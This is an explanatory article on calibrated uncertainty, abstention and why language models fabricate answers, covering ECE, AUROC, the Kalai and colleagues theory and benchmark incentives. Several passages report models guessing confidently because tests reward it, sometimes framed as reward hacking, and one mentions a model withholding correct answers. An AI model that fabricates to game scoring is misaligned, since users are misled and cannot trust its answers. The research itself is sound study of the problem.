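# Calibrated uncertainty in neural networks and why models answer questions beyond their knowledge

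## Calibration, unfamiliar inputs and declining to answer

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and people use such models to answer questions. Some of those questions lie outside anything the model learned in training: the birthday of a minor official, say, or the outcome of a battle that never took place. A person in that position can say "I don't know". Language models often give a specific and false answer instead, as fluently as they would name the capital of France. Most researchers call this hallucination. The narrower word fabrication suits the problem better, because it covers only specific false statements that come with no sign of doubt. The alternative is to decline, which means giving no specific answer for lack of knowledge. (Refusing a harmful request is a different matter, even if the two can look alike on the screen.)

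Researchers working on calibrated uncertainty try to estimate how likely each of a model's answers is to be right. With good enough estimates, a developer could have the model decline to answer whenever the estimate is low. But an estimate can be good in two separate ways, and much confusion in this field comes from mistaking one for the other.

### Why the probability of the words is not enough

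The probability a language model assigns to an answer measures how likely the model is to produce that exact string of words, not how likely the string is to be true. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program picks one token and appends it, and the model then runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

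The probability a model gives to a particular answer can differ from its confidence in the fact, partly because a fact can be worded in many ways. Asked for the capital of France, a model might put 50% on "Paris", 20% on "It's Paris" and 25% on "The capital of France is Paris". Together these put 95% on the same fact, though no single wording gets more than 50%. Another reason is that how often people write something down doesn't match how often it is true. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, cite the finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

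Post-training also separates the probability a model assigns to a word from the probability of the event that word describes. A base model has learned only to predict the next word, and post-training turns it into an assistant, largely by rewarding good answers. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model rewarded for correctly predicting the next toss does best by always answering "heads". The reward therefore pushes the probability of the word "heads" towards 100%, even though the probability of the coin landing heads is still 60%. Wagner and Abend conclude that treating an assistant's word probabilities as its confidence is a category error, and that researchers should instead have the model state a probability in its answer.

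A base model's word probabilities can carry information about whether its answers are right, but that information has to be extracted. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. When base models answered in a few words or a single sentence, this confidence closely matched how often they were right across several sets of questions. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke the match, and so did having the model reason at length before answering.

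### Calibration

Confidence, from here on, means any number between 0 and 1 attached to an answer, wherever it comes from. Calibration is agreement between that number and the frequency of being right. In the standard definition, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write as

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

a hundred answers at 80% confidence should include eighty right ones. No single answer can be calibrated or miscalibrated. The property belongs to a set of answers, and it can change when the questions change.

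To check it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with this result:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 400 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| 70–80% | 300 | 75% | 65% | 10 points |
| 50–60% | 200 | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| 30–40% | 100 | 35% | 35% | 0 points |

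This model is overconfident, and most so where it is most sure. A plot of the same figures, with accuracy against confidence, makes a reliability diagram, in which perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the table down to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where bin m holds nₘ of the N answers. Here that comes to 0.4 × 15 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 10 points, or 0.10.

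A low ECE over a whole test set can hide poor calibration on some of its questions. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a multilingual model with an ECE of 0.045 over all its Portuguese test items and 0.312 on those about dates and times. ECE tends to come out too high in small groups, which accounts for part of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it. A model can likewise be very overconfident on unfamiliar questions and still have a low overall ECE if they make up a small part of the test.

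### Overconfident classifiers and the usual repair

Much of the interest in calibration among deep-learning researchers stems from work by Guo and colleagues. A 2005 study had found that neural networks of the time were typically well calibrated on two-way classification. Guo and colleagues tested the far larger image classifiers of 2017 and found that they were more accurate, but that their confidence scores were much too high. A 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.53%.

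Guo and colleagues' explanation starts with the training loss, which penalises a network for putting low probability on the right label. Once a large network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence. Its confidence then rises on new images too, where it is wrong more often. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse. Calibration was also worse in deeper and wider networks and in those with weaker regularisation (the penalties that keep a network's weights small), though they did not claim to have shown that these differences were the cause.

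The repair they recommended, temperature scaling, has become standard. A classifier computes a raw score zₖ, called a logit, for each class k, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number T first:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. With scores of 3, 1 and 0, the top class gets 84% at T = 1 and 63% at T = 2. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out examples, without changing the network. The largest score stays the largest, so the answers and accuracy do not change. On the 110-layer network, tuning this single parameter reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

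*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested newer image models and found that, unlike the earlier overconfident ones, they were underconfident on familiar data. Temperature scaling still helped. One of the models, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time, and scaling cut its ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. But temperature scaling assumes that future inputs resemble the held-out examples, and it sometimes made calibration worse when the images were severely corrupted. At the worst level of corruption, it raised the ECE of a model called EVA by 0.034. A temperature fitted on familiar inputs therefore does not guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar ones.

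### Discrimination

Calibration does not imply discrimination, which is how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) shows this with a model that answers 1,000 questions, attaches 60% confidence to every answer, and gets 600 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its confidence scores don't help in deciding which answers to withhold, because the 400 wrong answers have the same score as the 600 right ones.

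The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) states the convention that ties count as half. A score of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones. The model above has 600 × 400 = 240,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and all of them are ties, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

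Here it is beside two other imaginary models that also get 600 of 1,000 questions right:

| Model | Confidence attached | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 60% to every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| Graded | 90% to 500 answers (450 right), 30% to the other 500 (150 right) | 0 | 0.81 |
| Inflated | 99% to each right answer, 98% to each wrong one | 0.39 | 1.00 |

The inflated model's percentages are unreliable, since it reports near-certainty on every answer and is wrong 40% of the time. However, a cut-off between 98% and 99% removes every error and no correct answers. A developer could easily make the model calibrated as well as discriminating by using held-out questions to relabel its two confidence values. Relabelling can't help the flat model discriminate, because it gives every answer the same confidence. Temperature scaling can't improve discrimination either when there are two classes,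 because it leaves the ranking of answers, and therefore AUROC, unchanged.

AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so it also works for signals that were never probabilities, such as how often a model repeats an answer when asked again. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers it to ECE for that reason. However, AUROC doesn't measure whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, which a user who reads the number will want to know. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) observes that work on uncertainty over meanings has mostly reported ranking measures and neglected calibration. For preventing fabrication, neglecting calibration is less serious than neglecting ranking, because declining the right questions depends first on the ranking.

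### Coverage and the price of declining

The idea of a classifier with an option to reject goes back at least to C. K. Chow in 1970, who worked out when a rejection costs less than a likely mistake. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the line from there to a 2010 paper by Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener, which put the matter as a trade-off between two quantities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, define them for language models. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

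coverage = answers given / questions asked

risk = wrong answers given / answers given

Reporting only coverage or only risk can mislead badly. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives false answers to only 0.05% of all questions, and the second to 8%. Yet the second might do just as well if it also answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Even declining at random reduces the number of false answers. If the flat model withholds 500 of its 1,000 answers at random, the expected number of wrong ones falls from 400 to 200, but the risk stays at 40% because random choice doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If the graded model withholds the 500 answers it marked at 30%, it is left with 450 right and 50 wrong. Its risk falls to 10%, but it also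 withholds 150 right answers.

Tightening the cut-off traces a curve of risk against coverage, and methods should be compared at the same coverage to be fair. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) measured such a curve on 300 questions about videos. The share of answers that were wrong fell from 23.6% at 98.7% coverage to 9.4% at 63.7% and 1.9% at 17.3%. A usable confidence score should produce this general decline, though the last figure deserves little weight because it rests on about 52 answers, one of them wrong.

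Yona and colleagues collected published AUROC values for factual questions and found that they cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with almost perfectly calibrated confidence scores and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing wrong answers from 25% to 5% of all questions meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. The loss was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and became negligible only from about 0.95 upwards. The 52% figure is closer to a bad case than an average one, because it comes from synthetic scores and the low end of the published range. Still, it suggests why a developer might tolerate some fabrication, since any cut-off strict enough to prevent most of it also withholds correct answers.

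### Not knowing, and questions with no single answer

A model's low confidence can come from ignorance, chance or ambiguity. A model split evenly between two birthplaces for a minor poet lacks a fact that more training text could supply. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. When a model assigns 50% to heads for a fair coin, the uncertainty comes from chance, and more training would not reduce it. A question can also be ambiguous, as with "When did the war end?", which has no single right answer until somebody says which war.

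Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, say a model should ask for clarification when a question is unclear, and look the answer up or decline when it lacks the knowledge. A single confidence score does not show which response is needed, and the 18 models they tested were generally better at recognising a defective question than at recognising their own limits. Ambiguity also makes calibration harder to measure. As *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) notes, the common calibration methods assume one right label for each item, so when questions are ambiguous, even how many answers a model got right is open to dispute.

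### Three ways for a question to be unfamiliar

Epistemic uncertainty should be greatest on inputs unlike the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution, or OOD. But a question can be unlike the training data in several respects. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, drew the distinctions with unusual sharpness by training a small model on Classical Chinese and nothing else:

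- **Strange form.** The input is in another script or notation, such as English text or mathematical symbols.
- **Strange subject.** The language is familiar but the topic is not, as when someone asks in good Classical Chinese what Bitcoin is.
- **Familiar form with a missing fact.** In the twentieth year of his reign, the emperor Taizong orders his general Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire. The emperor, the general and the phrasing all belong to the histories the model learned from. The campaign never happened.

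Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. In Chen and colleagues' test, English prompts had 123 times the perplexity of ordinary classical prompts, and prompts on modern subjects had about 2.5 times. Nine prompts about dynastic history, six of them with invented content, had lower perplexity than the ordinary prompts. Prompts about matched real events had lower perplexity still, so invented content does raise perplexity, but far less than a foreign script does.

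Unfamiliar inputs are hardest to detect when only a fact is missing, and this case matters most for fabrication. Detection methods have plenty of evidence when the script or subject is new, but little when the question is about an invented battle or an obscure person's birthday. For the birthday, the training text is full of sentences with the phrase "she was born on", and only the one date is absent. The question's form prompts the model to answer, and the model has had ample practice producing such answers.

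Benedikt Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found similar evidence when he tested whether a model's confidence in its answer reveals that the question should not have been answered. In the one model he tried, confidence separated questions about countries with made-up names from questions about real countries with an AUROC of 0.90, but a made-up name is itself a strange word. He then tested five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of these questions rested on a false premise in otherwise ordinary language. A false premise differs somewhat from a missing fact, but both can occur in questions that look familiar. The AUROC of answer confidence on these questions ranged from 0.49 to 0.58 across the five models, which is close to guessing.

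## Why training produces models that guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, traced fabrication to two stages of training. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict text. They proved that it will then generate errors about facts it had no way to learn, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Post-training ought to remove those errors, but developers judge the result largely by tests that score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses scores higher. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, revised the argument for *Nature* and added experiments. Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech.

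### Generating text and judging it

A model trained only on true sentences could avoid producing false ones by always outputting "I don't know" or by only reciting its training text. Either strategy would make it bad at predicting new text, though, and pretraining optimises prediction. So Kalai and colleagues had to show that a model that predicts text well, after seeing a finite sample of it, will generate some falsehoods.

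They did this by comparing generation with a task that sounds easier, which is looking at a finished statement and deciding whether it is valid. Take all the plausible statements in some domain and split them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then build a test in which half the items come from the training distribution, and so are valid, and the other half are errors picked evenly at random. Any language model can serve as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to accept a statement if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and to reject it otherwise. The share of this test that the model gets wrong sets a floor under the share of its own output that is false:

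error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures a kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total probability that the training distribution gives to them.

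Suppose the domain is one person's birthday and the model has no information about it, so it gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore classifies the false half of the test correctly and the true half incorrectly, for a misclassification rate of 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

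The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. The model gives each false statement above the threshold a probability of more than 1/|E|, but the test gives it a weight of only 1/(2|E|), so these statements add at least twice as much to the generated errors as to the test errors. Below the threshold, the test errors are valid statements that the model rejects. Their weight in the test is half the probability that the training distribution puts below the threshold. A calibrated model puts the same total probability there. Very little of it can fall on valid statements, since there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

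The bound is useful only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(probability) over the training text. If a model put too little probability on the statements above the threshold, raising all of their probabilities by the same factor, then rescaling the whole distribution to sum to 1, would lower the loss. δ equals the size of the loss's slope with respect to that factor, so it is zero when the loss is at a minimum. The bound does not constrain a model that always declines to answer, because δ is very large for that model, since it puts all its probability on a sentence that is much rarer in the training text.

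The comparison with classification is useful because statisticians already understand why classifiers fail. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell "Greetings" from "Greatings", and models seldom misspell. Other errors arise because the model is poorly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and they suggest that processing tokens rather than letters makes counting harder. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Some facts have no pattern to learn. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares them to pets' birthdays, which no algorithm could learn to predict from photographs, however advanced it was.

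### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The theory gives an expected error rate for base models on arbitrary facts like this one.

The number comes from an idea of Alan Turing's, which I. J. Good published in 1953. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet in the net is roughly 20%. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass, and they estimate it from the things seen exactly once.

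Now suppose that a training text states birthdays 1,000 times. Forty famous people account for 800 of these statements, at twenty each, and 200 other people appear once each. The singleton rate is a share of the statements, not of the 240 people, so it is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. If someone collected more birthday statements from the same source, about 20% of them would be about people missing from the training text. A base model can only guess those people's birthdays, and it will almost always be wrong, so its error rate on birthdays should be at least about 20%. The 200 singletons are not the source of these errors and are used only to estimate how often the missing people would come up.

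The full result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E| is the number of wrong answers available for each question. The third term matters more than the informal version suggests. With a billion birthday statements, a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the guaranteed error rate is 18.9%. With a million it is only 7.7%.

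The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves this by treating the answers to unseen questions as if they were drawn at random after training. It can do so because those answers had no influence on training. The model's classifications are already fixed when the answers are drawn, so on those questions they are wrong half the time on average. The general bound doubles that half, which gives an error rate equal to the whole missing mass.

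The supplement also describes a learner that comes close to this minimum. It memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly on everything else, and its error rate is about equal to the singleton rate. This learner shows why adding more "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough. It declines unseen questions exactly as often as the writers of that text did, but they declined when they themselves lacked the answer. An obituary states the birthday because the family knew it, so a model that imitates obituaries will state a birthday even when it doesn't know the right one.

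Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the experiment that the *Nature* paper cites in support. They began with very simple models that choose each item based on the one before it, trained on 10,000 samples of film facts (actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year). As they raised the singleton rate from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. A final share of 50% rather than 100% is consistent with the theorem because its bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate.

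They then reduced fabrication by deliberately making calibration worse. They trained T5-Small, a small transformer, on invented biographies with a singleton rate of about 28%, and repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training. False statements in freely generated biographies fell by about 40%, probably because the model became overconfident about the repeated facts and generated them more often. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers prompted for a particular fact, so the method offers little to someone asking about an obscure person. The effect also depended on the type of model. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased fabrication, and early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

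This is good evidence for the general relationship in small models with artificial data, but it isn't entirely independent. The paper's listed reviewers are A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala. For real models, researchers have to estimate both missing mass and miscalibration indirectly, as *Innovation* (2026) notes. The theorem also assumes that each answer is random, unrelated to every other answer, and expressible in only one way. Birthdays come close to meeting these assumptions, but many other facts don't, because a person's name or profession gives some clue to the answer.

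### How a calibrated model can fabricate

Kalai and Vempala published an earlier version of the theorem in 2024 under the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Despite the title, the theorem doesn't rule out using calibrated confidence to prevent fabrication, because "calibrated" has two meanings here. In the theorem it describes the distribution of text a model generates, in particular whether certain groups of statements come up as often as they do in the training text. The proposed cure relies on calibration in the earlier sense, which concerns confidence in an answer.

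The unknown birthday shows how both can be true. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is that date's actual chance of being right. If a program samples a date and prints it, the result is false 364 times out of 365. If the program instead treats 1/365 as the model's confidence and declines to answer whenever confidence is that low, the user gets no false date. Only the rule for turning the probabilities into an answer has changed. A model trained to decline like this no longer imitates its training text, in which people state birthdays. Its δ is large, so the theorem places no useful minimum on its errors.

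So the theorem does not make fabrication inevitable in the assistants people use, as Kalai and colleagues note. They point out that a database of questions and answers, joined to a calculator and programmed to output "I don't know" for everything else, would never fabricate. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the work, Vempala (2025) said that post-training could in principle reduce the fabrication rate to zero.

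Well-calibrated confidence does not protect users from false answers if neither the model nor the user acts on it. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model could answer every question wrongly and still have no calibration error, as long as it gave each answer 0% confidence.

### Why guessing wins on tests

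Post-training reduces fabrication in practice. Kalai and colleagues do not dispute this, but they try to explain why so much fabrication remains. Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so declining never scores better than guessing, however poor the guess. For example, a model with a 1-in-365 chance of naming the right birthday has an expected score of 1/365 if it guesses and 0 if it declines.

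Penalising errors changes this. Suppose that a wrong answer costs L points and declining scores 0. For a model that is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p × (1 + L) is greater than L, which means that answering pays only when

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L)

Here is how the threshold moves, with an answer that is 60% likely to be right as an example:

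| Penalty for an error (L) | Threshold (t) | Expected score for a 60% answer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Decline |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Decline |

With L = 1, the average score is the net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. A tester can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for declining. If declining earns 0.75 points and an error earns nothing, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the chance of being right is above 75%, the same threshold as with a penalty of 3.

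OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One of them asks in which years Santa Anna was vice president. The last two columns below apply the formula to OpenAI's figures:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |

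o4-mini is two points more accurate than the more cautious model, but it gives nearly three times as many false answers. The more cautious model still guesses too often. It was wrong on 26 of every 48 questions it answered, and with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it would have scored higher by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues later reran the comparison and found much the same pattern. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. They then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% correct, slightly ahead of o4-mini at 20.2%, so its lower accuracy had come from declining to answer, not from knowing less. Guessing raised its correct answers by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9,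 so only about one in eleven of the extra answers was correct, but a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would still score it higher.

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, most of them from HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, two widely used collections. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's changes to a program work. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so a fabricated answer may well score higher than an honest "I don't know". The count slightly overstates the problem because some of the nine benchmarks barely involve factual guessing. IFEval, for example,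 checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas.

Giving the model a search engine raises accuracy but does not remove the incentive to guess. Whenever a search turns up nothing useful, guessing still earns a higher expected accuracy score than declining to answer.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some national exams do it. Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. Under the usual closed rubric, the model isn't told how its answer will be scored, and no single level of caution can be best for every penalty. A model that is told the penalty can in principle answer more freely when it is small and decline more often when it is large.

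In February 2026 they tested whether the choice of rubric affects how a method for reducing fabrication looks to a developer. They took a simple method. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then checks whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, the user gets the first one, and otherwise the model declines. They tried this on all of SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. Each cell gives the average score per question, without the method and then with it:

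| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the method lowers by 3 to 13 points for every model. A developer who tracked only accuracy would reject the method, even though it improves every model's results in the other three columns.

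Part of that success comes from how the researchers set up the test. When the open rubric set no penalty for errors, the model had no reason to decline, so they replaced the consistency check with a prompt to choose the better of the two answers. The gains of only one or two points in the third column therefore come from a different procedure. The second column also shows that a penalty rewards caution even when the model isn't told about it. The benefit of stating the penalty is visible in the scores without the method, which at L = 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. Claude Opus 4.5 also adjusted in the other direction. When told to make its best guess, it went from 37% right to 46%, which suggests that it had been withholding a fair number of correct answers.

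The models did not adjust nearly enough when errors became expensive. They declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but at L = 3 and L = 9 all four had negative scores without the consistency method. A negative score means that the share of answers that were right was below the threshold. At L = 9, where a model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right, fewer than 90% of the answers each model gave were correct. Declining all 4,326 questions would have earned zero and beaten every one of them. (Whether smaller, openly available models follow stated penalties is a question for the section on choosing when to decline.)

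### Missing evidence and objections

The weakest part of the account is the link between benchmark scores and training. Kalai and colleagues show that benchmarks reward guessing, and they argue that developers in effect optimise for those scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. That is plausible, but they did not measure it. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review of models that reason before answering, lists the idea that rewards favour answering as a hypothesis. It calls for an experiment that randomly assigns different reward schemes, then compares fabrication, useful coverage and unnecessary declining on the same questions. OpenAI's release of gpt-5-thinking-mini also counts against a strong version of the claim, in which leaderboard scores decide everything. The model declined to answer half of the SimpleQA questions and had lower accuracy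 than its predecessor.

A false answer might come from missing knowledge or from the incentive to answer anyway. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them by experiment. The paper proposes separating them by comparing requests for obscure but real publications with requests that have no true answer. The model probably can't retrieve a reference in either case, but the honest response would differ.

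Citations are awkward for the singleton result as well. Authors publicise their work, so a typical paper appears on a personal page, in a CV, on a publication server and in other papers' references. Few papers should be singletons, and yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues answer that their result gives only a minimum, and that a neural network may simply be a poor way to store titles compared with a database. This is consistent with the theorem. It also means that a low singleton rate does not guarantee few fabrications, so for one of the best-known kinds of fabrication the singleton result has little to offer. (Counting how often a fact appears in the training text is still worth trying as a warning sign, and the section on checking claims against that text takes it up.)

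Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics have a practical limit, because users rarely state how bad an error would be. Someone who asks for a lift's weight limit needs a more careful answer than someone who is curious about an acronym, but neither will add "wrong answers lose 9 points" to the question. A model that adjusts well to stated penalties might still judge unstated ones badly. Only closed-rubric tests, with penalties suited to each question, would reveal that.

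Some critics doubt that companies would want such models. InfoQ (2025) quoted a Hacker News commenter who noticed that the improved model declined more than half the time and thought nobody would use it. The worry is reasonable, but the 52% applies to SimpleQA, and many everyday questions are about things a model has seen hundreds of times. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* adds that consumers want confident answers and that estimating uncertainty takes more computation. The consistency method, for example, runs the model three times for each question. The essay concedes that the extra computation is worthwhile where errors are expensive.

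*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that incentives can make a model guess less often but cannot give it any internal sense of what is true. This objection partly fails against Kalai and colleagues, because a model can avoid fabricating without learning any new facts if it declines when it should. GPT-5-mini gave far fewer false answers than o4-mini, although the two had about equal knowledge. The objection is stronger against the hope that better scoring will be enough. All four leading models still gave too many wrong answers when told that the penalty for one was 9. Training with penalties can make a model decline more often, but it will decline the right questions only if its internal computations differ between facts it has learned and facts it has not.

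## What a model registers about an invented event, and what it says

Predicting text can teach even a small model to tell real history from invented history to some degree, without teaching it to express doubt about the invented kind. Chen and colleagues found this with the Classical Chinese model described earlier, which is tiny by current standards at 318 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained it for about ten hours on 1.56 billion tokens of histories, Confucian classics, sutras, medical books and poems, after removing every English letter and Arabic numeral. It is a base model, so any admission of ignorance in its output has to come from imitating those texts.

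### Real, invented and half-invented history

The main test used 276 openings of historical passages, 92 in each of three groups. The first group described real events, such as the general Huo Qubing marching out of Longxi. The second described events that never happened, such as Li Jing's campaign against the Arab Empire. The third added an invented deed to a real event. In one of these, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination in 1057, as he really did, and then presents the emperor with the art of flying.

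Chen and colleagues measured the model's perplexity on each opening. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σᵢ log P(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens) )

A model that chose evenly among 31 tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 31. The average perplexity was 31.3 for real events, 74.7 for invented events and 132.8 for real figures with invented deeds. With 92 openings in each group, differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

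Memorised sentences could have produced the same pattern, so Chen and colleagues searched the training text. No complete real opening they checked appeared more than once, but pieces of the real openings were more common. The phrase about Huo Qubing leaving Longxi appears 40 times, while the phrase for conquering the Arab Empire never appears. The model has therefore probably learned which people, places and deeds go together, which is a modest kind of historical knowledge. This would also explain why the third group had the highest perplexity, since a familiar name makes certain deeds more likely to follow and the invented deed isn't one of them.

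None of this made the model's output more cautious. In one opening, the admiral Zheng He returns from the far west with the art of flight. This opening had a perplexity of 133.7, about average for its group. In the model's continuation, the emperor has the invention successfully tested in the palace garden and orders the Ministry of Works to "build ten flying boats" to patrol the seas.

### Doubt as a courtly formula

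To measure expressed doubt, Chen and colleagues sampled 30 to 50 answers to each prompt at each of seven points during training and searched them for phrases such as "not known", "never heard of" and "how could one know?". On average, these phrases appeared at a rate of 8.3% on familiar questions and 3.5% on unfamiliar ones. If the phrases reflected ignorance, they should have been more common on unfamiliar questions.

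Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal to court etiquette. In the histories, a minister asked for advice often begins with "This foolish minister does not know" before giving a long, confident answer. The model learned the phrase as a way to begin answers to familiar kinds of questions. It had no such template for a question about Bitcoin, and answered with a passage on the jade tablets that feudal lords presented at court.

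The size of the reversal deserves little weight because the seven measurements come from one training run and so are not independent. Chen and colleagues call the result suggestive. There is stronger evidence that doubt did not increase on unfamiliar questions, which is what one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' account of imitation.

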